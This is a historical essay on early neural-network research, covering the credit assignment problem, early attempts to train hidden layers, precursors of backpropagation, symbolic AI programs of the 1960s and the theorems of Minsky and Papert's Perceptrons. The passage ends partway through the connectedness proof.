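Rosenblatt listed five deficiencies of perceptrons with one adjustable layer: they generalized poorly, could not pick out the parts of a complex scene, might have to be very large, might take too long to learn, and depended heavily on the trainer. He thought they might have to be so large mainly because they could not separate a scene into parts. Suppose a perceptron has to give the sum of a million digits. If it can't attend to one digit at a time, it must be able to represent all 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A machine that adds as people and digital computers do, reading one digit at a time and updating a running total, needs only about 10⁸ states.

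Rosenblatt closed his book with fifteen open problems and called two of them "the most baffling impediments" to progress. One was separating a figure from its background, and the other was recognizing abstract relations, such as one shape being inside another. Minsky had written in 1961 that perceptrons could probably never recognize the class of figures with two separate parts, a task closely related to the connectedness problem in his later book with Papert. In his preface, Rosenblatt recommended Minsky's article as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition".

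The fourth problem on the list was to find an efficient way to train the connections before the last layer. Rosenblatt counted this among the "mopping-up" operations, in areas where he knew some success was possible. He badly underestimated the difficulty, since neither his group nor Widrow's nor SRI's found a dependable method in the 1960s.

J. K. Hawkins gave the problem more weight in a 1961 review of self-organizing systems, published in the same volume of the *Proceedings of the IRE* as Minsky's article. According to Olazaran, Hawkins used exclusive-or (XOR) as his example of a function that needs an intermediate unit. He called the limits of a single layer extremely severe, because the share of functions it can compute approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. A threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and only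 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. Hawkins knew that several layers could compute any function, but he wrote that nobody had found a general criterion for training the intermediate layers. An engineer who read the *Proceedings*, the main American journal in the field, could therefore have learned about the XOR problem, and why adding a layer did not solve it, eight years before *Perceptrons*.

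### Which weight to change

In a network with one adjustable layer, every weight acts directly on the output, so a wrong answer shows which way to change each one. Rosenblatt measured how much this helps with a version of the bar experiment in which the trainer signaled only that an answer was wrong, and the program changed the weights in a random direction. Two of the ten perceptrons reached perfect performance within 2,000 pictures, whereas all ten had done so within 300 when the direction was supplied.

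A weight leading to a hidden unit affects the output only through that unit, and if the hidden unit is a threshold unit, a small change in the weight usually leaves the unit's output the same. In the working version of the XOR network with one hidden unit, for example, both inputs connect to the hidden unit with weights of 1. Suppose training has reached only 0.5 for each, and all the other numbers are already right. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit's sum is 1, which is below its threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 0. The output unit then receives 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds its threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 when the right answer is 0.

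Correcting the output unit's weights cannot fix this. The hidden unit is off in all four cases, so the output unit has only the two inputs to work with, and a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. The weights into the hidden unit have to rise, but the trainer cannot tell this from the error. The output stays the same whether the trainer raises one of these weights from 0.5 to 0.6 or lowers it to 0.4. Only an increase of more than 0.5 has any effect.

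Smooth units remove this difficulty. A common type replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The table compares the two kinds of network as one of the two weights into the hidden unit rises and the other stays at 0.5.

| Weight | Threshold units: hidden, output | Smooth units: hidden, output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.378, 0.678 |
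| 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.401, 0.668 |
| 1.1 | 1, 0 | 0.525, 0.611 |

With smooth units, even the small step from 0.5 to 0.6 brings the output closer to 0. The chain rule of calculus gives the direction without any trial. Let h be the hidden unit's output, y the network's output and t the wanted answer, and measure the error as E = ½(y − t)². In the starting position h is 0.378, y is 0.678 and t is 0. The effect of the weight on the error is the product of the effects along the path between them:

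1. The error changes with the output at the rate y − t = 0.678.
2. The output changes with the output unit's sum at the rate y(1 − y) = 0.218.
3. That sum changes with the hidden unit's output at the rate −2, the weight of the connection between them.
4. The hidden unit's output changes with its own sum at the rate h(1 − h) = 0.235.
5. The hidden unit's sum changes with the weight at the rate of the input, which is 1.

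The product is about −0.07. Because it is negative, raising the weight lowers the error, and a rise of 0.1 should lower it by about 0.007. The error actually falls from 0.230 to 0.223.

Researchers now call this method backpropagation because the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The product of the first two numbers is the same for every weight in this network, so the program computes it once and reuses it. One backward pass finds the slope for every weight with roughly as much computation as running the network forwards once more. Finding the slopes by trial in a network with 10,285 adjustable numbers, such as the digit network in the previous section, would take 10,285 extra runs for each picture. Training repeats the backward pass many times, each time changing the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It can still get stuck at a point where every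 small change makes the error worse but a larger one would reduce it.

The curve also has to bend. If each unit just passes on its weighted sum, several layers can compute nothing that one layer can't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Rosenblatt knew that chains of linear units were inadequate, and he had studied units with graded outputs in a separate chapter. But when he tried to train the hidden connections, he used all-or-none units.

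### Attempts to train a second layer

Widrow came close to backpropagation. The rule he published with Hoff moves a single unit's weights down the slope of the squared error, which is possible because it uses the weighted sum before the threshold is applied. In an interview that Liu quotes, Widrow said that backpropagation could not have worked with his group's neurons because their "quantizers" were sharp. The rule could bypass the threshold in an output unit, but a hidden unit's threshold blocked the error signal from reaching the weights behind it.

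His group trained the Madaline differently. Suppose five Adalines vote on an input whose correct answer is +1, and their sums are 0.6, 0.3, −0.2, −0.9 and −1.4, so the vote is three to two for −1. The training method adjusts only the Adaline with a sum of −0.2, since it needs the smallest change to switch its vote. Olazaran reports that William Ridgway, one of Widrow's doctoral students, found in 1962 that this usually reached a solution if the machine had one. The method works only because the rule for combining the votes is fixed.

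Widrow then tried to make the second layer adjustable as well. His 1962 procedure first looked for the smallest set of changes in the first layer that would correct the output, and changed the second layer only if no such set existed. Olazaran quotes Widrow's report that this worked well in experiments, but the one network Widrow described in detail had only three Adalines in the first layer and one in the second. Decades later, Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule. Both statements can be true, because a procedure that works on four units may fail on a much larger network. The rule chooses the unit that is easiest to change for the current picture, but changing that unit may not help with the other pictures.

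SRI's researchers were stuck at the same point. Nilsson recalled in 2009, in a passage Liu quotes, that various groups knew how to adjust one layer or another, but that changing the weights in more than one "stymied us all". He remembered Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, trying one scheme after another by hand on squared paper. A recollection after more than forty years calls for some caution, but Duda and Nilsson had admitted the same gap in the theory to the Air Force in 1965.

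Rosenblatt had the most developed method, and even called it a "back-propagating error correction procedure". It gives each association unit an error of its own, worked out from the error at the output and the weight between the two:

- If a unit is on and its signal pushes the output the wrong way, the procedure tries to turn it off, with probability p₁.
- If a unit is off and its signal would push the output the right way, the procedure tries to turn it on, with probability p₂.
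- If a unit is off and its signal would not help, the procedure still tries to turn it on occasionally, with a small probability p₃, in case other pictures need it.

The ordinary error-correction rule then adjusts the unit's incoming weights. In the XOR example, the output is too high, the hidden unit is off, and its connection to the output is negative. The second rule therefore applies, and the hidden unit's incoming weights rise. The chain rule gives the same direction, and the signs in Rosenblatt's first two rules are those of modern backpropagation. But his procedure chooses units at random, with no measure of how much each one contributes to the error or how close it is to switching.

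He had a good reason for using chance, since he proved that a procedure without it can fail even when a solution exists, if the procedure has only local information. His example has two inputs, two association units and two outputs, and all the weights start equal. The two association units then always receive identical corrections, so they stay identical, while the task requires them to differ. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 work on backpropagation, recalled in an interview quoted by Liu that he had at first dismissed the method partly because of this argument. Random starting weights are enough to avoid the problem.

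Rosenblatt also proved that his procedure eventually finds a solution, with probability 1, if one exists and the output weights stay within bounds. The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. In simulations of the bar task, he used small networks that had trouble when their inner connections were fixed. Some had only 20 association units for 40 pictures, so in many cases they could not have learned the task without changing those connections. With 50 adjustable connections to each unit and probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, these networks overtook those with fixed connections. But if the inner weights changed too quickly, learning became unstable, because the association units changed their responses while the output unit was still adapting to the old ones. Rosenblatt therefore had some evidence, from one easy task, that two layers could learn together, but he still listed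 an efficient method as an open problem.

Rosenblatt's four-layer perceptron trained its inner connections without using the output error. If one picture regularly follows another, the connections between the units they activate grow stronger, and unused connections decay. After being shown many objects moving from left to right, the machine can give the answer it learned for an object on the left when that object appears on the right. This directly addressed the overlap problem. Rosenblatt derived equations for the outcome but admitted that few of them were easy to turn into numbers. Kesten studied whether the process settles when each picture is drawn at random with odds that depend on the one before. But such a machine learns which pictures tend to follow one another, whether or not that helps with the task, and it has no way of finding the hidden unit that XOR needs.

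### Methods that American AI overlooked

In 1965, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Kiev, published a way to train networks with many layers. Each unit takes two inputs and combines them in a polynomial, which can include their product. The program fits the coefficients to the desired outputs by least squares. It then tests the units on held-back examples, keeps the best, and uses their outputs as inputs to a new layer. It stops when another layer no longer helps. These units are more powerful than threshold units, and a single one can compute XOR exactly, as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A 1971 paper described a network with eight layers.

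This method avoids the credit assignment problem because every unit in every layer is trained to predict the final answer by itself, which gives each hidden unit a known target. However, each layer is fixed once the next one is added, and a unit that is useful only in combination with others may be discarded. Ivakhnenko and Lapa showed that deep networks could be built and trained in the 1960s, but they did not show how to correct a hidden unit according to its effect on later layers.

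Engineers who calculated flight paths had the mathematics for that. In 1960 Henry Kelley published a gradient method for finding the best path for an aircraft or rocket, and Arthur Bryson developed a similar one at about the same time. The steering at each moment affects the position at the next. To find how an early steering change affects the final result, the calculation runs backwards from the end of the flight and multiplies the effects along the way. If each moment is a layer and the steering settings are weights, this is the same calculation as backpropagation. But Kelley and Bryson applied it to vehicles whose equations they already knew, not to machines that learn from examples.

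Shun'ichi Amari did apply gradients to learning machines, in a 1967 paper on adaptive pattern classifiers published in English in an American engineering journal. The paper proposes changing a classifier's adjustable numbers after each example in proportion to the slope of the error, and analyzes the trade-off between fast and accurate learning. It deals mostly with linear classifiers but extends the method to more general ones. By Amari's account, his student Saito then simulated a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, which learned to separate classes that were not linearly separable. This is the closest anyone is known to have come to the missing method before *Perceptrons*. The evidence is limited, because the simulation results were published in Japanese and one small demonstration does not show how reliably the method worked. Amari's proof of convergence also assumes an error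 surface with a single lowest point, which multilayer networks do not generally have.

Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish, contains the efficient backward calculation for any computation made up of differentiable steps. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. The thesis includes a computer program but no neural networks. He published some of the results in English in 1976.

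Paul Werbos connected the calculation with neural networks and had great trouble interesting anyone in it. By his own account, which Liu quotes, he arrived at it in the early 1970s by turning Freud's idea of emotional energy flowing between memories into mathematics. When he asked Minsky for support, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos's committee at Harvard first doubted the mathematics and then judged a simplified version too trivial for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis contains the algorithm, but he did not publish its application to neural networks until about 1982. Werbos is the only source for these conversations. If he remembered Minsky's reply correctly, the all-or-none neuron was still an obstacle to the use of smooth units thirty years after McCulloch and Pitts proposed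 it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has written several histories of the field, credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with the first working deep networks, Amari with the first multilayer network trained by gradient steps, and Linnainmaa with modern backpropagation. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as inventing a method for neural networks. Schmidhuber uses a broad definition. He traces the first neural network to the least-squares fitting of straight lines around 1800, because a network without thresholds does the same arithmetic. On a narrower definition, Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors contained a tool that others later applied to networks. Hinton has replied that Rumelhart found backpropagation independently, after people in other fields had, and that Hinton's own contribution was showing that it could learn interesting internal representations.

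Liu considers the search for a "real inventor" pointless, since people keep reinventing an idea until it starts to work. He also doubts that anyone could have done much with backpropagation in the 1970s. That doubt is overstated, because by the arithmetic in the previous section, a mid-1960s computer could have trained a small network to read digits in an hour or two. The network would not have matched human vision, but it would have given Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group a working example of what they had failed to build.

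## What symbolic programs achieved, and why neural-network groups moved away

By 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a working symbolic program called the Logic Theorist. It proved theorems about "and", "or", "not" and "if" from the five axioms in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and his colleagues gave it the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

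One of the theorems is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which means that if a statement implies its own denial, it is false. One of the axioms is (A ∨ A) → A, where ∨ stands for "or". Replacing A with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. The book defines "if X then Y" as "not X, or Y", so the part in brackets can be rewritten as p → ¬p, which completes the proof.

When substitution failed, the Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and added A to its list of problems. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the field, called the program a landmark but not "a brilliant success" by human standards. Newell and his colleagues had tried several rules of thumb for discarding hopeless problems and starting with easy ones, but these hardly improved the program's overall efficiency. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that used a systematic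 method. On an IBM 704 it proved all of the more than 200 theorems of this kind in *Principia* in under three minutes, not counting the time for reading and printing. Wang's method also finds a proof whenever there is one, which the Logic Theorist could not guarantee. Minsky answered, fairly, that Newell and his colleagues were less interested in these theorems than in how to solve difficult problems in general. Even so, the Logic Theorist, the most famous early symbolic program, was much worse than Wang's program at proving them.

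Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, kept its method separate from the subject of the problem. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. In one puzzle, a monkey has to reach bananas that hang too high, in a room with a box. The difference is height, so the program selects climbing on the box. The box has to be under the bananas, so pushing it there becomes a new goal, which requires the monkey to walk to the box. By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had used the program on eleven kinds of problem. But the problems were small, and a person had to describe each one in suitable terms and list the possible actions.

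At MIT, Minsky's student James Slagle wrote a program for his 1961 thesis that did calculus. To integrate x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2), for example, it can proceed as follows:

1. Substitute x = sin y, which turns the problem into integrating tan⁴y.
2. Substitute z = tan y, which gives z⁴/(1 + z²).
3. Divide, which gives z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²).
4. Integrate each term from a table of standard forms, which gives z³/3 − z + arctan z, and change back to x.

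Choosing the substitutions is difficult because most of the possible ones don't lead to a solution. Slagle tested the program on 86 problems, 54 of them from MIT's freshman examinations, and it solved all but two. He had supplied the table and the list of substitutions, and the program did not add to either.

Minsky acknowledged this advantage in a 1968 passage that Olazaran quotes. He explained that such programs solved much harder problems than self-organizing systems because they began with suitable methods and specific facts. He proposed postponing the question of how a machine acquires knowledge until researchers better understood how to represent and use it. An examination score for Slagle's program and a recognition score for a perceptron therefore measure different things, since the perceptron had to find its weights from examples.

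### Solid objects from line drawings

Larry Roberts, another MIT student, had experimented with an adaptive network for pattern recognition in 1960. For his 1963 thesis he wrote a program that did not learn, but it could do several things perceptrons could not. It started from a photograph of plain blocks, found the places where brightness changed sharply, and fitted straight lines to them. It then compared the line drawing with three stored solids (a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism), which it could stretch, turn and move.

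A box seen from a general angle shows seven of its eight corners. Each corner has two coordinates in the picture, which makes 14 measurements, while the box has nine unknowns: three side lengths, three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. If the program has chosen the wrong solid, it will usually find no values that fit all the measurements. A small box nearby and a large one farther away can look the same in the picture, so Roberts assumed that every object rested on the ground or on another object.

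The program could therefore recognize a block from a new view and divide a compound object into simpler solids. Rosenblatt had listed both generalization and the separation of a scene into parts among the weaknesses of his machines. But Roberts's method depended on flat faces, clean edges and a short list of known shapes. It could not have distinguished two people's faces or handwriting.

### A checkers program that learned

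Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice, and described it in 1959. It scored a position by a weighted sum of properties such as mobility and control of the center, much as a threshold unit adds up its inputs. The weights could be corrected before a game ended, by comparing a position's score with the score reached by looking several moves ahead, assuming the best play by both sides. If the formula gave a position 3 but looking ahead gave 5, the formula had undervalued the position, so the program gave more weight to the properties that counted in its favor.

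One lucky game could mislead such a program. Minsky explains that Samuel dealt with this by keeping a running average for each property. A new result counted for 1/16 of the average at first, and for only 1/256 after a few hundred results. He also fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces, because otherwise the program could have eliminated its errors by giving every position the same score.

Samuel reported that the program learned to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of play. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong amateur, and the win received a lot of press attention. In 1966 it played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

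Neural networks were therefore not the only systems that could learn. Samuel wrote a list of 38 properties, and his program used 16 at a time, replacing the least useful with others from the list. It could not add new properties to the list, just as Rosenblatt's Mark I could not change the connections to its association units.

### Minsky's path from learning machines to symbols

Minsky began with neural networks. In 1951 he and Dean Edmonds, a fellow graduate student, built SNARC, a machine of about 40 randomly connected units that imitated a rat learning its way through a maze. A biographical note published with Minsky's interview *The problem with perceptrons*, recorded in 2011, calls it the first neural network simulator. Each unit had a control knob that set its probability of passing on a signal. When the imaginary rat did well, the operator gave a reward, and a motor turned the knobs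 of the recently active units. Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton covered the theory of such networks and their use as models of the brain.

Two years later he was one of the main organizers of the summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, an introduction to his 1961 survey, the meeting did not produce the dramatic advances its organizers had hoped for, but it set the new field apart from related ones.

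By 1961 Minsky doubted that learning by reward, the principle behind SNARC, could achieve very much. In a simple version, each reward moves the probability of an action a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If the fraction is a tenth, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.55. But a game of chess may depend on a million internal decisions and gives only one result by which to reward them. He pointed out that giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions contribute more or less independently. He thought that many people working on random neural networks "do not feel the urgency of this problem".

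Minsky made the same complaint about a symbolic system. Richard Friedberg of IBM had tried to make a computer learn to write 64-instruction programs by rewarding individual instructions whenever the whole program succeeded. The system solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as choosing programs at random. Minsky attributed this partly to the credit assignment problem and partly to what he called the "mesa phenomenon", in which most small changes make no difference and a few make a large one. The threshold units in the previous section had this difficulty too.

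Minsky objected more specifically to the way perceptrons add up weighted evidence. He showed that this is the best way to classify a picture if each property is independent of the others within each class. Each property then multiplies the odds in favor of a class by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The method fails when the information is in the combination of properties. In exclusive-or, for example, each input is on in half of the yes cases and half of the no cases, so neither input gives any evidence by itself and both should have a weight of zero. Minsky, like Rosenblatt, thought it impractical to have a separate unit for every combination.

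Minsky wanted programs to describe a scene instead of only classifying it. A description would name a relation and the things it connects, such as "above (circle, triangle)". Any of those things could be another description, so a program could use the same few procedures on part of a picture as on the whole. Minsky was working on such a scheme himself, so he had a stake in the comparison. In 1961 he argued against perceptrons mostly on grounds of probability, saying that random connections were extremely unlikely to produce enough useful properties for abstract patterns. He conceded that for printed characters of standard size and position, even using single points of the picture as properties worked surprisingly well.

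### SRI: from Minos to Shakey

The SRI group's own results gave it reasons to stop working on neural networks. In one early test that Olazaran describes, Minos had to sort 75 slides showing 15 military map symbols, each in five slightly shifted or rotated versions. After 75 passes, it was still making about five mistakes per pass when the projector broke down and ended the test. Minos had trained on these same slides, so it would probably have done worse on new ones. The group had no way to train a second layer, and its second Army contract for Minos ran out in January 1966. Charles Rosen recalled that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". Nilsson still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but thought the group had gone about as far as it could.

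Other work also attracted the group. Duda and Hart told Olazaran that research on machine vision, especially Roberts's, had impressed them. Rosen had long been interested in robots, and he gathered 15 to 25 people who considered ideas for three or four months before settling on a mobile robot. By his account, persuading ARPA to fund it took another year and a half to two years. Hart said the robot project started in 1966, so if Rosen remembered correctly, the planning began in about 1964, while the group was still working on Minos.

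SRI hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, who taught the others LISP, the main language of symbolic AI. The robot, Shakey, used a television camera to update an internal model of its surroundings and a planning program to choose its actions. It could find its way around large blocks and move a block from one room to another. Like Roberts's program, it needed a simple environment, and its rooms contained little besides the blocks.

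Olazaran thinks Minsky probably had considerable influence on the change, because Minsky had been a consultant to SRI and knew Minos well. The evidence is circumstantial, and none of the SRI researchers Olazaran quotes on the change gives Minsky's advice as the reason. SRI chose robots, the part of symbolic AI closest to its earlier interest in perception. Minsky encouraged work on robots but described it as something of a hobby, and he preferred work on symbolic problem solving.

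### Widrow: from Madaline to telephone lines

Widrow left neural networks for signal processing, rather than symbolic AI, after his group failed to find a general rule for training several layers. The learning rule he had developed with Hoff, which engineers now call LMS ("least mean squares"), was already working in signal processing.

An echo canceller for a telephone line shows why one layer was enough. The echo is roughly a sum of delayed, weakened copies of the outgoing signal. A filter can estimate the echo by multiplying each delayed copy by a weight and adding the results. It then subtracts this estimate from the incoming signal. Suppose the outgoing signal is always +1 or −1, and the echo is a single delayed copy at half strength. The filter's weight starts at 0, and each correction removes a fifth of the remaining error.

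| Correction | Weight afterwards | Echo remaining |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.256 |

After ten corrections, about a tenth of the original echo remains. The filter needs no hidden units because the right answer is a weighted sum, and no threshold because the answer is a quantity rather than a yes or no.

Widrow's first big success of this kind was an antenna that combined signals from several receivers and learned to ignore interference from a particular direction. At Bell Laboratories, Robert Lucky developed adaptive filters that corrected distortion on telephone lines, and others there developed the echo canceller. Olazaran reports Widrow's estimate that a modem with an adaptive filter could send four times as much data over the same line. Widrow described the filter in a modem as a neural network with one neuron.

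Widrow told Olazaran that the lack of success with multilayer networks was, if anything, the reason he switched to antennas. He could prove mathematically that the antennas worked, and his group was "all delighted". He placed the change at about the time Hoff left for Intel, in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was founded only in 1968. Publication dates are a more reliable guide. Lucky's first paper on the subject appeared in 1965, and Widrow's paper on antennas in 1967.

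### Time-sharing and LISP

Symbolic programmers also had better access to suitable computers. Most programmers in the early 1960s handed in a deck of punched cards and waited hours for the result, so a misplaced comma could delay the work by a day. With time-sharing, a computer switched rapidly between programs so that many people could use it from their own terminals. Someone testing rules of thumb for a game or a proof could change a line and see the effect at once.

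LISP, which John McCarthy developed at MIT from 1958, made such changes even easier. In an ordinary table, items occupy consecutive places in memory, so inserting one near the beginning of a table of 1,000 means moving almost all the others. LISP stores each item with the address of the next one, so an insertion changes only a couple of addresses. This suits formulas and plans, which grow and change as a program works on them. Neural networks benefit much less, because the weights usually stay in the same places and only their values change. Training also takes long stretches of arithmetic, which time-sharing does not shorten.

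ARPA concentrated its support for AI on MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford, and Olazaran concludes that their researchers and students had privileged access to computers. SRI did not have a digital computer for its simulations until June 1964, four years into the Minos project. Rosenblatt had been using an IBM 704 since 1957, although Rosen remembered the lack of computers as a general handicap and said that even Rosenblatt had none for simulation. Widrow worked at Stanford, one of the three universities ARPA favored. Lack of access slowed SRI down, but it cannot explain why all three groups failed to train several layers.

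### Newell's date for the split

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that in the early 1960s everyone working on mechanical models of thought still went to the same conferences. They disagreed about whether to use symbols or continuous quantities, work on problem solving or recognition, look to psychology or the physiology of nerves, and build machines that performed well or machines that learned. At first, a researcher could combine these choices in almost any way. Gradually, researchers split into two groups, one choosing the first option in each pair and the other the second. People who worked with continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, and AI researchers ended up in computer science.

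Newell judged that this process was "essentially complete by 1965", although he could not name an event that marked its end. Olazaran suggests that the crisis in neural-network research was that event. Newell was writing almost twenty years later, and he warned that he was a partisan in some of this history. He also acknowledged that the division soon weakened in one respect, because work on robots brought recognition back into AI. At SRI, for example, researchers had switched to symbolic AI but still needed their machine to see.

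The timing of the departures from SRI and Widrow's laboratory broadly supports Newell's date. *Perceptrons* came out too late to have caused them, though Minsky's objections had been in print since 1961 and SRI's researchers knew him personally. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when the book appeared, but the two California groups that had built the other large learning machines had stopped working on neural networks.

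## What Perceptrons proved

Minsky and Papert (1967) published most of the book's main theorems two years before it appeared, in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, a paper in a conference volume of the American Mathematical Society. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that a perceptron will learn a task if some setting of its weights performs it. Minsky and Papert asked which tasks have such a setting, and remarked that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on the question. This was a little unfair to Rosenblatt, who had proved that a machine with few association units can make only a tiny share of all possible classifications. But his result doesn't identify those classifications, so it can't be used to determine whether a given machine can recognize a circle.

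### Which machines the theorems cover

In symbols, a perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense answers yes to a figure X, the set of active points on a retina, when

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₘφₘ(X) > θ

The α's are the adjustable weights. Each function φ has the value 0 or 1 and takes the place of an association unit. It doesn't have to be a threshold unit, so in this respect the class is wider than Rosenblatt's.

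In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert asked what a parallel machine gains by combining many simple computations. The question makes sense only if each computation is simpler than the whole task. If one computation may itself produce the answer, the machine can compute anything, and Minsky and Papert wrote that without restrictions "we do not get a theory".

Minsky and Papert therefore limited the points each function may depend on, in two ways. A limit on number allows each function to depend on at most k points, anywhere on the retina. The order of a property is the smallest k for which some perceptron can compute it. A limit on diameter requires the points to lie within a small region. On a grid this also limits their number, but a function that compares two opposite corners depends on only two points and still breaks the limit on diameter. They began with diameter and later decided that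 order was the more interesting idea.

Convexity is a property of low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, so that the midpoint between any two of its points also belongs to it. For each pair of points with a midpoint on the grid, one function outputs 1 when both points belong to the figure and the midpoint does not. The figure is convex if these functions sum to less than 1. Each function depends on only three points, however large the retina.

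The restriction to limited order fits the machines people had built. When all 512 association units of the Mark I were in use, each could have at most 30 connections to the retina, so the machine could not compute any property of order 31 or more. The restriction also excludes Rosenblatt's wasteful solution of one association unit per picture, since each of those units would have to be connected to all 400 points. Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block nevertheless objected that the class was too narrow.

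### Parity

The parity theorem concerns the question of whether the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of points on the retina, so at least one function must examine every point. The proof has four steps:

1. **Rewrite the functions as masks.** A mask outputs 1 when all the points in a chosen set are active, so it is the product of their values. Any function of k points is a weighted sum of masks with at most k points each. For example, "x₁ or x₂ but not both" is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Replacing every function in this way does not raise the order.
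2. **Average over symmetries.** Moving the active points around doesn't change how many there are. If one set of weights computes parity, the same weights assigned to the points in a different order also compute it. Adding up the inequalities for every possible ordering gives a machine that still works, and in which all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. **Obtain a polynomial.** If s points are active, the number of active masks with two points is s(s − 1)/2, the number with three points is s(s − 1)(s − 2)/6, and so on. The machine's total therefore depends only on s, and it is a polynomial in s of degree at most k.
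4. **Count the sign changes.** The total has to be below the threshold for s = 0, above it for s = 1, below it for s = 2, and so on up to n, the number of points on the retina. It crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k is at least n.

With two points, parity is exclusive-or (XOR). If each of a machine's functions examines only one point, the total is a straight line, a + bs, where s is the number of active points. To compute XOR, the line would have to be below the threshold at 0, above it at 1 and below it again at 2. With three points and functions of two points, the total is a parabola. It can rise above the threshold at 1 and fall below it at 2, but it cannot rise above it again at 3. That requires a cubic, and therefore a function that examines all three points. To compute parity on the Mark I's 400-point retina, at least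 one association unit would need a connection to every point.

The averaging step is a special case of the group invariance theorem, which applies to any set of rearrangements that leaves a property unchanged. For instance, a machine that must recognize a figure wherever it appears can use the same weight for every shifted copy of a function. If each function depends on a single point, all the weights are equal, so the machine can only compare the figure's area with a threshold.

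### The size of the weights and the time to learn them

Suppose the machine has every possible mask, including one that is always on. Its total must be at least +1 when the number of active points is odd and at most −1 when it is even. T₀, T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the totals when 0, 1, 2 and 3 points are active. After averaging, the weights follow from the totals by subtraction.

| Mask | Its weight | Consequence |
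|---|---|---|
| always on | T₀ | −1 or less |
| one point | T₁ − T₀ | 2 or more |
| two points | T₂ − 2T₁ + T₀ | −4 or less |
| three points | T₃ − 3T₂ + 3T₁ − T₀ | 8 or more |

The signs of the totals alternate in the same way as the signs in the formulas, so nothing cancels, and the smallest possible weight doubles with each additional point. For n points, the mask covering the whole retina needs a weight of at least 2ⁿ, which is more than a million for 20 points. The magnetic rings in Tobermory had a little over 100 steps between their extremes, which would have been enough for only five or six points. *Perceptrons* similarly warns that above about 20 points, no simple analog device could store the full range of weights for some properties.

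Large weights also take a long time to learn. Error correction changes the weights of the active functions one step at a time, and the largest mask is active only when the entire retina is lit. With 20 points, the trainer has to correct the machine's answer to that single picture more than a million times. Such a retina has only 1,048,576 possible pictures, so a machine that memorized the right answer for each would finish sooner.

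The convergence proof gives only a weak guarantee here, as its mistake bound R²/γ² shows. R² is 2ⁿ, because all the masks are active when the retina is full. The weights in the table give the best possible margin, with γ² equal to 1/5ⁿ. The bound is therefore 10ⁿ corrections, or 10²⁰ for 20 points. Minsky and Papert thought it "vacuous" to cite the convergence theorem in such cases, because a machine with a finite number of settings could also find the right one by trying them all. They wanted to know how much faster a perceptron learns than such a search.

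These figures apply to parity computed with masks, which is an extreme case. If each unit may instead count the active points on the whole retina and fire when the count exceeds j, n units with alternating weights of +1 and −1 are enough, but every unit must examine every point. Minsky and Papert's opinion was that their examples of huge weights were typical, and later mathematics gives this some support. *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* (2012) cites a proof that for every fixed order d there are properties of that order whose weights, written as whole numbers, must grow roughly like n to the power nᵈ. A low order therefore doesn't guarantee practical weights.

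Minsky and Papert expected learning by adjusting weights to work well when someone had designed the functions for a task of suitably low order, and gave Samuel's checkers program as an example. They thought it had little chance when the functions were random and the task was of high order.

### Connectedness when each function sees a small region

A figure is connected if a path through neighboring active squares leads from any of its squares to any other. The proof that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognize this property needs only four figures. In this version, each figure has three long horizontal bars, stacked vertically. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar.

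| Left end joins the middle bar to | Right end joins the middle bar to | Connected? |
|---|---|---|
| top | top | no, the bottom bar is separate |
| top | bottom | yes |
| bottom | top | yes |
| bottom | bottom | no, the top bar is separate |

The bars are so long that no function can see both ends. The machine's total is therefore the sum of a left part, a right part and a part from everything else, which is the same for all four figures. Write L₁ for the left part when the joint goes to the top bar and L₂ when it goes to the bottom bar, and R₁ and R₂ for the right part. If the threshold absorbs the constant part, the machine needs

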